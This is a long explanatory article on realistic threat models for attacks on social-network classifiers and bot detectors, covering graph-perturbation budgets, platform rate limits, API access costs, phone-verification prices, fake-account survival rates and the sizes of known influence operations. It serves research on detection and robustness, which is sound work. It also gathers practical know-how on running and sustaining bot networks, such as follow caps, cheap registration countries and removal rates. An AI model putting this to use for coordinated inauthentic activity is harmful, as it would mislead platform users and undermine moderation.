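# Realistic threat models for attacks on social networks: what an attacker with only bot accounts can change

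## Threat models, attack budgets and fake accounts

Researchers study how far an attacker on a social network can mislead the software that sorts the platform's users and posts, or shift what those users believe. Most of them treat the platform as a graph, in which each account is a node and each friendship or follow is a link between two nodes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) let their attacker add or delete a link between any two nodes, up to a fixed number of changes, to spoil the training of a classifier. They name Facebook as an example of graph data. On a friendship graph, their attacker could delete a friendship between two real users. Someone who runs fake accounts on Facebook cannot do this, because only the two friends or Facebook can end the friendship.

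On Cora-ML, a citation network used to test the attack, about 19 per cent of the changes were deletions, and the rest were new links between papers already in the network. On Facebook, an attacker could not make any of the equivalent changes without controlling at least one of the two accounts involved.

### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and limits. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by stage, goal, capability and knowledge, and many papers likewise group the kind of action with the number of actions allowed. The distinction matters on a social network because a study can limit its attacker to deleting a single friendship and still be unrealistic if no real attacker could delete it.

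In *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, Wang and Gong (2019) attack a graph classifier, a model that labels accounts or posts using their own data and that of their neighbours. The paper is a good example here because they had fake accounts in mind. Their target classifier starts from some accounts with known labels, fraudulent or normal, and spreads reputation scores along the links until the scores settle. The attacker wants certain bot accounts to pass as normal. A bot account is one that the attacker creates or buys and runs by software, with or without human help. Wang and Gong measure success by the false negative rate, here the share of the chosen bot accounts that the classifier labels normal.

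They ask whether the attacker knows the classifier's settings and the labelled accounts, and how much of the graph the attacker can see. An insider might know everything. An outsider could collect part of the graph with a web crawler, and on a graph from the review site Epinions the attack was only slightly less effective when the attacker saw only 20 per cent of the normal users. The usual terms are coarser. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the whole system, a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker as one in between. But *BOCLOAK* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026) calls its setting black-box while giving the attacker the training graph and its labels, so readers have to check what a paper means by the term. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, makes a similar distinction for models of opinion, between an adversary who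 knows everyone's opinions and one who knows only the network.

In Wang and Gong's model, the attacker can add and delete only links that touch the chosen bot accounts. Links between two normal users stay as they are, so the model already excludes the impossible deletion. The attacker can change at most 20 links per chosen account, with 100 such accounts in the main tests, and every change has a cost. In one version, all changes cost the same. In another, changing a link between two bot accounts costs 1, a link to a real user's account that the attacker has taken over costs 10, and a link to any other real user costs 100. Wang and Gong warn that these figures only simulate differences in difficulty.

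Graded prices weakened the attack much more on a Facebook graph than on a Twitter graph with 21 million users. When the chosen accounts formed a connected group, the attack hid 94 per cent of them on the Facebook graph at equal prices and 68 per cent at graded prices. On the Twitter graph, the share hidden fell only from 88 to 85 per cent.

Even with graded costs, the model lets the attacker add a friendship with a real user at a fixed cost, while on the platform that user may decline. The Facebook attack made 1,934 changes at a total cost of 25,349. If no change had cost more than 10, the total would have been at most 19,340, so at least 67 changes must have involved real users whose accounts the attacker had neither made nor stolen. The starting position also helps the attacker. The Facebook bots were copies of the real users and their links, and Wang and Gong had joined copies to originals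 with 10,000 random friendships before the attack began. This gave each bot an average of about two and a half real friends, none of which counted against the attacker's limit.

### Follows have a direction

A Facebook friendship is mutual. Both people must agree to it, and either can end it. On Twitter (now X), one account can follow another without being followed back, so a graph of follows needs arrows. Each arrow is an outgoing link for the account that follows and an incoming link for the account being followed. The follower decides whether to make the link.

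An attacker can directly add a link only from an account it controls. Mukherjee and colleagues let a new bot account choose its outgoing links freely, but the attacker cannot force any human to follow it, and links between other accounts do not change. The attacker can give a bot followers by having its other bots follow it. Real users may also follow the bot, so a threat model needs an estimate of how many will.

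Analysts often work with undirected graphs, where what a bot can change depends on how the analyst defines a link. In Wang and Gong's Twitter graph, a link means that two users follow each other, so a bot that follows a thousand strangers and gets no follow back adds no links. If the analyst instead draws a link for every follow and ignores its direction, the same bot gains a thousand neighbours without the agreement of any of them. An attack that looks easy on the second graph may therefore be infeasible on the first, even for an attacker with the same abilities.

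### Attacks on a finished model and on its training data

A test-time attack, also called evasion, changes the model's input at prediction time but not the model itself. A training-time attack, or poisoning, changes the data used to train the model. Mukherjee and colleagues study evasion: the attacker adds a bot account and tries to get an existing detector to classify it as human. Zügner and Günnemann study poisoning.

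The same changes can have very different effects at the two stages. Zügner and Günnemann made changes to Cora-ML amounting to 25 per cent of its links. A model trained on the original network was 83 per cent accurate on the altered one, compared with 85 per cent on the original. A model trained on the altered network reached only 52 per cent, even when tested on the original. A threat model that doesn't specify the stage therefore leaves out something that can determine the attack's effect.

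On a platform, the training and prediction stages can overlap. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) point out that classifiers of this kind often learn from the same graph whose nodes they will label. A new account is then part of the training data even if it has no label, so an attack that assumes a frozen model is unrealistic in that setting. Adding accounts does not necessarily let the attacker set labels, which NIST treats as a separate capability. On most platforms, it is safer to assume that the attacker supplies a bot account's profile, posts and follows, while the platform assigns its label.

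### How researchers write a budget

An attack budget is the numerical limit that a study puts on the attacker's changes. Zügner and colleagues wrote it in 2018 in a form that later work has kept, with small variations:

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| \le \Delta$$

Here $A_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $A'_{uv}$ is its value after the attack, so the first sum counts the links that the attacker added or deleted. $X_{ui}$ records whether node $u$ has feature $i$, such as a certain word in its text, so the second sum counts changed features. The total may not exceed $\Delta$. The condition $u<v$ ensures that each mutual link is counted once. In a graph of follows, the first sum runs over ordered pairs instead, so two accounts that begin to follow each other use up two units of the budget.

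With a budget of 5, a bot account could follow three people and change two features of its own profile. An attacker could also use that budget to delete five friendships between strangers. Both attacks use the same amount of the budget because the formula counts changes regardless of who can make them.

The reason is partly historical. In work on images, researchers cap how far an attacker may change each pixel's value, so that people don't notice the change. Zügner and colleagues wanted an equivalent for graphs, which nobody can check by eye, so they added a statistical test to the cap: the distribution of links per node should look much the same after the attack as before. They demonstrated the method on a citation network, where links, unlike friendships, don't belong to two people who must both agree to them. "Unnoticeable" came to mean that the graph as a whole still looked normal, which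 doesn't require that anyone could have made the changes.

The 2018 paper names a set of attacker nodes and requires every change to involve at least one of them, so the attacker cannot delete a friendship between two users outside that set. An attacker node can still gain a friend without that user's consent. Zügner and Günnemann's attack of the following year has no such set. It caps the number of changes, preserves the distribution of links and leaves no node without links, but within those limits it can add or remove a link between any two nodes.

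A attack budget set as a percentage of links can look modest on a small test network but imply an enormous operation on a platform. The main tests of the 2019 attack allow changes to 5 per cent of the links, which is about 400 links on Cora-ML. On Wang and Gong's Twitter graph, which has 265 million links, 5 per cent would be about 13 million. *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) sets its largest budget at 20 per cent of the original links, which would be 53 million on the Twitter graph.

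A better threat model specifies which changes are possible separately from how many are allowed. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) first lists the "fragile" links in a directed graph, which the attacker can switch on or off, and keeps everything else fixed. It then caps the number of changes, both for the whole graph and for each node. For an attacker with only bot accounts, the list would be roughly the outgoing links of those accounts. A longer list with the same caps would describe a stronger attacker, and readers could see that the extra strength came from the added links.

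### Bot, hijacked and hired accounts

Whether a link belongs on the list depends on who controls the account at its tail, and an attacker can gain control of accounts in several ways. The attacker creates or buys bot accounts. A hijacked account is a real user's account that the attacker has taken over without the user's consent. A hired account also belongs to a real user, whom the attacker has paid or recruited to act for them.

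Studies freely mix bot, hijacked and hired accounts. Zügner and colleagues illustrate their attacker nodes with a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the label of another. Wang and Gong put hijacked accounts in their middle price group, and their top group covers users whom the attacker would have to bribe or compromise. The mixture matters because a hijacked account has a history and followers who chose to follow a real person, while a new bot account has neither. A hired account has both too, but its owner can refuse a request or quit. A strictly bot-only attacker acts only through bot accounts and the platform's ordinary functions. Researchers who let their attacker change even one existing user's links or profile are assuming hijacking or hiring, and they should state and justify that assumption.

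### Impossible powers and overlooked ones

A threat model for a social network can go wrong by giving the attacker powers that fake accounts don't provide. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, object that attackers usually control a few bot accounts and would struggle to alter a celebrity's. They therefore limit how many nodes the attacker may alter and exclude nodes with many links. These limits make the model more realistic, but the attacker may still choose the most useful targets among all the remaining accounts, most of which would belong to ordinary people on a real platform. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) repeats the general warning that a real attacker may be unable to change arbitrary links.

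A threat model can reasonably give an attacker unrealistic powers when the aim is to prove that a defence holds. *AGNNCert* (2025) does this deliberately. It describes fake users who edit their profiles, change some of their connections and open new accounts, but assumes an attacker who has full knowledge and can alter any links, nodes and features, up to a total number of changes. A defence that withstands this attacker also withstands a weaker one whose changes all fall within the same total. However, an attack that succeeds with impossible powers is not evidence that someone with only bot accounts could repeat it.

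The opposite error, which gets less attention, is to leave out something the attacker can do easily. The most obvious example is opening new accounts. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) says that changing existing nodes and links is less practical than adding new ones, because attackers can easily register users and connect them to others. (Registering and following are easy, but getting a friend request accepted is harder.) Wang and Gong make a smaller version of this error. For simplicity, they give deleting a link the same difficulty score as adding it, so a bot dropping a real user scores 100, although anyone can unfriend or unfollow without permission.

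A single budget can contain both errors. *AuditVotes* (2025), which offers a provable defence for graph classifiers, allows its attacker to add a certain number of links and delete a certain number among existing nodes. Those links include friendships between real users, which an attacker with only bot accounts cannot change. Because the budget does not allow new nodes, the guarantee does not cover registering an account and following one person, the first thing such an attacker would do, however large the two numbers are.

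## List what the holder of a fake account can and cannot change

The table below lists what an attacker with only bot accounts can and cannot do. In the middle column, the other person is a real user whom the attacker does not control. If both accounts are bots, the attacker can agree on behalf of the second.

| The attacker controls alone | Another person has to agree or act | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
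| The bot's name, biography and picture | Another user adds the bot to a list on X | Other users' profiles |
| The bot's own posts and comments, including deleting them | Real users reply to them or reshare them | Other users' posts and comments |
| Following a public account on X, or unfollowing it | A real user follows the bot, or lets it follow a protected account | Follows between two other people |
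| Sending a friend request on Facebook, or ending a friendship | The other user accepts the request | Friendships between two other people |
| The bot's own likes, ratings, votes and reports | Real users like, rate or vote the same way | Other users' votes, and the platform's decision on a report |
| When the bot acts, from the day the attacker gets it | Real users interact with the bot over months or years | The platform's record of when the account opened and what it has done |

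On X, the holder of a fake account can normally follow another account without approval, according to X's *Following FAQs*. But users who protect their posts must approve each follower, as X's *Help with common following issues* explains, and any user can remove a follower later. The bot can then follow a public account again, so the link may be broken and restored repeatedly. A study that keeps every bot's follows in place to the end of the experiment assumes that no user removes a bot.

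On Facebook, the bot controls only the friend request, so the friendship itself belongs in the middle column. On Reddit, the relevant actions are mostly posts, comments and votes inside communities. Volunteer moderators do most of the moderating without Reddit's involvement, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, so a threat model should allow for moderators removing a bot's post.

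### How fast a bot can act

X lets an account follow up to 400 others a day. Once the account follows 5,000, a further limit applies, which X (2019) calculates for each account from its ratio of followers to follows. Beyond that point, even the bot's outgoing links depend on incoming ones. If $n$ bots act for $t$ days and none goes past 5,000, their total number of outgoing follows $F$ satisfies

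$$F \le n \times \min(400\,t,\ 5000)$$

This allows 100 bots to make 40,000 follows on the first day and a total of 500,000 by the thirteenth. Wang and Gong's limit of 20 link changes per bot is small by comparison, since any X account could make 20 one-way follows in a day.

The formula gives an upper limit, and a real operation would probably stay well below it. X's rules forbid accounts from following large numbers of unrelated accounts in a short time, and X may lock an account that follows too aggressively.

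An unverified account on X can now publish 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. Roboin Blog's *Can you only post 50 times a day on X?* (2026) reports that X's help page gave the limit as 2,400 posts a day until an update in mid-May 2026. X still mentions 2,400 updates further down the page, and doesn't explain whether that figure now covers only verified accounts. A threat model that relies on such a number should give the date the writer checked it and state whether the bots are verified. Facebook and Reddit set their own limits.

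### Forbidden actions are still possible

X bans all automated likes and any bulk or automated following. It requires automated accounts to carry a label and AI-written replies to have prior approval. An attacker can break these rules but risks losing the account. These actions therefore stay in the left column of the table, and the threat model should account for the risk of suspension.

Limits on X's API (application programming interface), which outside software uses to read from and write to the platform, are firmer because the software cannot make a prohibited request. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its API changelog, shows how quickly these limits change. In August 2025, X removed likes and follows from the free plan to combat abuse and platform manipulation. Since February 2026, software on the self-serve plans can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted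 the replying account. In April 2026, X removed follows, likes and quote posts from all self-serve plans.

The February change moves replies from the left column to the middle one, but only for software that uses a self-serve plan. Enterprise customers are exempt, and people who use the website can reply as before. A threat model should therefore state which channel the bots use. The daily caps on follows and posts apply either way, since X counts actions from the web, mobile devices and the API together.

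### Why some features cost more to fake

A bot detector works from features, which are measurable properties of an account such as its age or the number of hashtags in its posts. The table gives a rough guide to how hard each feature is to fake. An attacker can rewrite a biography in seconds and use a language model to write posts cheaply. The number of accounts a bot follows can rise only as fast as the caps allow, and a bot gains real followers only if other people cooperate. An attacker has to wait for a new account to age, and can delete old posts but not backdate new ones.

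Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, asked how well a detector would work if it ignored the text. The attacker in this study runs a network of accounts, has a language model such as GPT-4 and can fill in new profiles at will. The attacker cannot change the platform's record of when an account opened, what it posted and whom it followed, or how many lists other users have added it to.

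Katyal used 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled by hand, 1,045 of them as bots. One classifier was trained on 24 "behavioural" features of the account and its history, and another on 12 features of the biography and one sampled post. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human, which is 0.5 for guessing. The behavioural classifier reached 0.977, the text classifier 0.830, and a classifier trained on both sets of features 0.981.

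To imitate a bot operator who uses a language model, Katyal then edited the bots' posts in a test set of 730 accounts. The edits reduced the numbers of web links, hashtags and mentions to human levels, changed all-caps text to ordinary case and shortened runs of exclamation marks. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. A harsher test replaced the values of the text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests.

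It could hardly have done anything else, because none of its 24 features uses the text. The informative result is how well history alone separated these bots from these humans. Katyal expects the damage from a real language model to fall between the results of the two tests, neither of which used one.

The history features are also easier to fake than their name suggests. Thirteen of the 24 describe the account's names or how complete its profile is, and the attacker sets most of these freely. However, removing either the name group or the profile group lowered the AUC by only about 0.001, while removing the group based on account age and daily rates lowered it by 0.010, and removing the group based on follower and follow counts lowered it by 0.006. Those last two groups include counts of the bot's own posts, likes and follows, which an attacker can raise within the caps. Katyal did not test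 an attacker who does so.

Katyal calls the history classifier and the combined one statistically indistinguishable, but the paper's significance test gives p = 0.008 for the difference between them. The difference is only 0.0035, but it may matter to users, since adding the text features reduced the number of humans wrongly flagged from 14 to 9 of the 416 in the test set.

A bigger concern is that 46 per cent of the human accounts in the sample had a verified badge, against 1 per cent of the bots. These people were far more prominent than ordinary users were in 2017 and 2018, when the original project collected the data, and a classifier would probably be less accurate at telling ordinary people from bots. The badge once depended on the platform's judgement, but it has been easier to get since X introduced paid verification in late 2022. How hard a feature is to fake depends on the platform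 and the year, so an old dataset is not enough to establish this for a threat model.

Katyal excludes "sleeper" bots, whose owners build up normal-looking activity for years, and stolen accounts (called hijacked accounts here). Aged accounts bought on the grey market are a harder case. Katyal mentions them as a common workaround with its own costs and traces, and concedes that they can defeat features based on age and posting rate. Buying an account changes who holds it but not the platform's record, so the right-hand column of the table still holds. But a bot-only attacker may buy accounts, so treating every bot as new in a threat model needs justification. Katyal suggests that detectors could look for a sudden change in behaviour, such as six quiet years of hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. The study did not test this because it used no data on how accounts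 behave over time.

### A threat model written as platform actions

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a set of accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and wants chosen posts to look popular and reach more communities. The accounts can join communities, write and delete posts and comments, upvote, and time these actions to fall within minutes of each other. They face rate limits, moderation and the risk of suspension. The paper's dataset covers 30 days of the site, from late January to late February 2026, and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments.

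Mukherjee and colleagues leave out malware, stolen credentials and break-ins to the platform's own systems. This rules out accounts hijacked by these means, so the attacker they consider lacks most of the powers in the right-hand column of the table.

The dataset's structure makes it easy to check an attack against the list. All but 3,100 of its 162,024 timed links record something an account did, such as commenting on a post. The rest record which posts appeared in snapshots of the site's feeds. An attacker can try to influence what appears in the feeds but can't add these links directly, because the platform chooses what to show. A study that let its attacker add them would be assuming that the attack succeeds.

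The threat model doesn't yet specify how many accounts the attacker holds or how often each can act, so a reviewer could tell which actions are allowed but not whether a particular attack is too large.

Coordinated action may increase a post's engagement and visibility. In their main analysis, Mukherjee and colleagues looked for posts on which at least five agents commented or voted within ten minutes. These posts received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts, though that figure is partly circular because the burst's own comments and votes count as engagement. The posts also appeared in the snapshots about 3.4 times as often, or about twice as often with accounts linked to the platform itself excluded. Mukherjee and colleagues rightly treat this as an association, because a post that is already prominent may attract a burst.

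### What an outsider can see

The attacker in *MoltGraph* doesn't know the full detection system, but can see whether a post appears, draws a response or disappears. This is a sensible default for other platforms. X tells users which limit they have reached, while Reddit's public description of its detection in 2023 mentioned little more than automated tools, human review and user reports. *RoBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that bot operators can't see the whole network or how the detector works. A study that gives the attacker the detector's settings, its training labels or unlimited queries should explain how the attacker would get that access.

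An outsider can see more of the network than of the detector, but X limits and charges for this access. X's *Rate limits* lists API requests for looking up follows, likes and reposts, most of them limited per 15-minute window. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that X has replaced flat-rate plans at \$200 and \$5,000 with payment per use. X caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million post reads a month, and reading more requires an enterprise plan.

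In its pilot of October 2025, X charged \$0.01 for each user record. At that rate, the profiles of the 21 million users in Wang and Gong's Twitter graph would cost about \$210,000, not including the lists of whom they follow. A fifth of the profiles would cost about \$42,000. Current prices may differ, but the same calculation lets a reader judge an assumption such as "the attacker sees 20 per cent of the network" by its cost. Since April 2026, a developer has paid only \$0.001 for each record of their own followers or follows, so an attacker can watch the accounts connected to a bot for far less than it would cost to map the platform.

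X also forbids scraping (collecting data with software outside the API) and threatens violators with permanent suspension. An attacker might break this rule too, so a threat model should specify whether it assumes scraping and how much data that would yield.

Reddit controls access to its data mainly through approval. According to a mirrored copy of its *Responsible Builder Policy*, anyone who wants to take data through the API must first get explicit approval, and applicants must not misrepresent their purpose. *Reddit*, an assessment by the research group NetLab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), found that in Brazil, the EU and the UK, the API returned data directly to holders of approved accounts.

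Researchers may be able to get data that an attacker can't. X, for example, has a separate arrangement for non-commercial research under the EU's Digital Services Act. The graph in a published study is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could collect. A more defensible assumption is that the attacker sees the public profiles and links around its own bots, what happens to the bots' posts, and any larger sample its stated budget would buy.

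## Estimate how many accounts the attacker can hold

Many studies express the attacker's accounts as a percentage of a network's users. One per cent is a million accounts on a platform with 100 million users, but only 100 in an online community of 10,000 members. A threat model should state the number of accounts so that readers can compare it with account prices, removal figures and the sizes of real operations.

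### Accounts created, standing and old enough

Each number needs a label showing which accounts it counts, since an attacker who has created 10,000 accounts may have only a few hundred left. Standing accounts are those that exist on a given day. Only some of them will be active at the same time, and only some will have lasted as long as the attack requires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker adds 50 accounts a day and the platform removes 5 per cent of the existing ones each day. The total grows until the platform removes 50 a day, which happens at 1,000 accounts. At a daily removal rate of 10 per cent, growth stops at 500. With $c$ new accounts a day and a daily removal rate $r$, the number standing after $t$ days is

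$$S_t = \frac{c}{r}\left(1-(1-r)^t\right)$$

which approaches $c/r$. The attacker gets 90 per cent of the way there in 45 days at the lower removal rate and in 22 days at the higher one. After a year, the attacker has created 18,250 accounts in both cases, so a count of created accounts would overstate the standing ones about 18 or 36 times.

The removal rate has an even larger effect on the number of old accounts. At 5 per cent, about 215 of the 1,000 standing accounts are at least 30 days old, compared with about 21 of the 500 at 10 per cent.

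How long an account must last depends on the attack. A day may be enough to vote in a short poll. A bot on X needs at least 13 days to reach 5,000 follows, and at a 5 per cent daily removal rate only about half of a batch would last that long. If X deletes a bot's follows along with the bot, the earlier ceiling of 500,000 follows for 100 bots would fall to about 257,000.

Standing accounts may also sit idle. If each of the 1,000 accounts acts on one day in five, about 200 are active on an average day. A study in which every bot votes within the same hour assumes that the operator can run all of them at once.

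A constant removal rate is a simplification, because platforms catch many fake accounts almost immediately and the survivors tend to last longer. Suppose the platform catches 40 of each day's 50 new accounts on their first day and then removes 2 per cent of the rest each day. The attacker would hold about 500 accounts, as in the 10 per cent case, but roughly 270 of them would be at least a month old instead of 21. If account age matters to the attack, a writer should estimate first-day losses separately.

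### What a verified account costs

Most platforms verify new users by texting them a code, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost \$4.93 in Japan, \$0.26 in the US, \$0.10 in the UK and \$0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The worldwide average was \$0.10 for X and Instagram and \$0.11 for TikTok. An attacker can usually register an account in a cheap country and use it to reach people in an expensive one. This is harder on Telegram and WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number's country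 code. Verifications averaged \$0.89 on Telegram and \$1.02 on WhatsApp.

At \$0.10 per verification, the 50 daily accounts in the example would cost \$5 a day if every verification succeeded. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. If the attacker also pays for failures, each working account would cost 48 cents at the first vendor and about 11 cents at the second.

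The index covers only part of the market. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers started from the ten vendors with the most web traffic and preferred those that published prices and stock through an API. This favours large, open, automated sellers and misses private suppliers and the infrastructure that state actors often have themselves. The average also gives more weight to verifications in plentiful supply, whatever their quality. The researchers suspected one of the big vendors of selling virtual numbers, which platforms can block more easily.

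For a threat model, the more serious bias is that price evidence alone will usually overstate how many accounts an attacker can hold, because the price of verification excludes the cost of software, internet connections, staff and making accounts look normal. At \$0.10 each, a budget of \$100,000 would buy a million verifications, but the attacker might not be able to keep a million accounts running.

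### An experiment that bought fake engagement

A yearly experiment by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga provides evidence on account survival. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms from 28 fake accounts of their own, then bought engagement for the posts from ten commercial providers. The providers delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and the researchers identified 30,011 accounts behind this engagement.

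The paper gives the price of the main purchase as €252. It gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, whose two parts (€130 and €121) nearly add up to it, so the cost of the main purchase is uncertain. The experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments came to about \$230, which suggests that the amount was at least similar.

The researchers checked the accounts five weeks after the purchase and the engagement after four weeks. The table also gives average account prices from three markets. The last column is calculated from the five-week figures, assuming that each platform removed accounts at a constant rate.

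| Platform | Price of one account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement left after four weeks | Equivalent daily removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% | 8.8% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% | 4.8% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% | 2.3% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% | 1.4% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% | 0.7% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 83% or 68% | 0.1% |

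TikTok has two engagement figures because the report's text and table give different numbers. The text groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers, which fits the higher figure better.

The invented rate of 5 per cent is close to X's. An attacker adding 50 accounts a day would level off at about 1,050 accounts at X's rate and about 3,600 at Facebook's. At TikTok's rate, the total would still be growing after years, so the length of the operation matters more than the final level. After one year, nearly 15,000 of the 18,250 accounts added would remain.

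These rates could be too high or too low for another attacker. The accounts had already lasted long enough to deliver an order, so the figures leave out any that the platforms caught at registration. That loss can be large, since Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that the researchers created automatically. On the other hand, commercial providers probably use the same accounts for many customers, which makes those accounts easier to spot than a careful operator's. User reports did little to speed up removal. When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of its sample within five days.

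Removing an account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts but left 70 per cent of the engagement, and Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. A threat model should therefore use the survival rate of likes if the attack depends on a visible like count, and the survival rate of accounts if it depends on accounts that keep posting or following.

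Buying engagement also gives the attacker no lasting control of the accounts. The 30,011 accounts supplied about 71,000 comments, likes and shares, or two to three each on average, and the providers kept the accounts afterwards. The buyer would have had to place another order to make them build up a history or follow a chosen user. A threat model that allows rented bots should limit the number of actions the attacker can buy as well as the number of accounts.

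Ready-made accounts are also cheap. An account on X cost 1.3 euro cents on average, much less than the ten-cent average for verifying one. Perhaps sellers verify accounts where it costs least, or the cheapest accounts are of poor quality. The two sources are not fully independent, since Trementum ran the experiment and supports the development of COTSI.

### What removal totals can show

Platforms' own removal totals are far larger. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fake accounts made up about 4 per cent of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5 per cent in the fourth. Anyone writing a new threat model should check the edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* with data for the first half of 2026.

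These totals combine the accounts of every spammer, scammer and propagandist on the platform, so none of them describes a single attacker. Meta also counts personal profiles that people set up for a business or a pet. It leaves out the millions of sign-ups it blocks each day but includes accounts it catches within minutes of their creation, so many of the 1.1 billion never became lasting accounts.

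The totals also vary widely from year to year. Meta acted against 6.5 billion fake Facebook accounts in 2021, 2.62 billion in 2023 and 3.5 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*. VAB, a trade body for video advertising, has a commercial interest in making Facebook look unsafe, but it took the numbers from Meta. A rise can mean more attempts, better detection or both.

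TikTok's worldwide removals fell from 143.8 million in the last quarter of 2025, as ITWeb reports, to 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*. For the second quarter, 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan* reports that TikTok prevented the creation of more than 352 million accounts. Because this figure counts prevented accounts and not removals, it does not show a fourfold increase over the first quarter.

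*TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US operation removed 14.6 million existing fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and prevented 64.8 million spam accounts from being created. As of January 2026, X's latest report covered 2024, according to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues.

Comparing the number of fake accounts that remain with the number removed each day gives an estimate of how long a fake lasts. Social Media Today reports Meta's estimate of remaining fakes as about 4 per cent of more than 3 billion monthly users, or at least 120 million accounts. Meta removed about 7.5 million a day in the third quarter of 2025. If the number of fakes was roughly stable, dividing 120 million by 7.5 million gives an average lifetime of about 16 days. This is rough, partly because Meta states the percentage for daily users, a smaller group. Lifetimes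 also vary widely, since some accounts last minutes and others must last for months.

### How large known operations were

The most direct evidence of how many accounts one attacker can hold is the size of real operations, but recent counts are hard to find. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East in 2025, but that figure covers a whole criminal industry rather than one attacker. The report also describes covert influence networks from Russia, Iran and China, but doesn't give the number of accounts in each. Meta broke up one of the Iranian networks in late 2025, before it had built a real audience.

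Individual operations with published sizes are older and much smaller. In 2023, Meta took down 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages and 15 Instagram accounts run by Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence campaign, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's unofficial copy of a news story, *Facebook china disinformation campaign transparency report*. In 2024, researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 X accounts run with generative AI, according to the University of Cambridge.

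Takedown counts leave out operations that nobody caught. They may also understate the size of the operations they cover, because they miss any accounts the platform failed to link to the rest. But a count can be too high if it adds up accounts that were removed over several months and never existed at the same time.

For one operation on one large platform, about 1,000 standing accounts is a reasonable starting point. A study could also test 10,000 to allow for a well-funded attacker or a platform that removes few accounts. These round numbers rest on a handful of cases. Assuming 100,000 would require evidence about the particular attacker or platform.

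### The same percentage on a platform and in a community

The table below converts two common percentages into standing accounts and shows how many new accounts a day the attacker would need at a daily removal rate of 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the daily numbers would double.

| Share of users | Platform of 100 million | New accounts a day | Community of 10,000 | New accounts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
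| 1% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 5% | 5,000,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 25 |

A million accounts would be about 130 times the number of Facebook accounts in the Spamouflage takedown. Verifications alone would cost \$5,000 a day at \$0.10 each. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues estimate that one Russia-based seller of fake engagement took in \$265,261 over two years, or about \$360 a day. A state might be able to afford a million accounts, but no known operation comes close to that size.

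Assuming 5 per cent is even harder to defend. Meta estimates that all fake accounts on Facebook, whoever runs them, make up 4 to 5 per cent of daily users. A study that gives one attacker 5 per cent of a platform in effect gives that attacker every fake account on it.

In the community of 10,000, the same 5 per cent is 500 accounts. The attacker in the first example already has 1,000, so they could move 500 in without creating any more. But moderators might notice 500 newcomers, and some communities only let older accounts post. If the minimum age were 30 days, about 215 of the attacker's accounts would qualify, roughly 2 per cent of the membership. So assuming 5 per cent is plausible for a community with open entry and light moderation, but needs more justification for other communities.

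A writer should also say what the percentage is a share of. Bots add to the membership, so 500 bots joining 10,000 people make up 4.8 per cent of the new total, and the attacker needs 526 to reach 5 per cent. It matters more whether the share is of all members or only active ones. If only 1,000 of the real members are active in a given week, 100 active bots are 1 per cent of the membership but 9 per cent of the active members.

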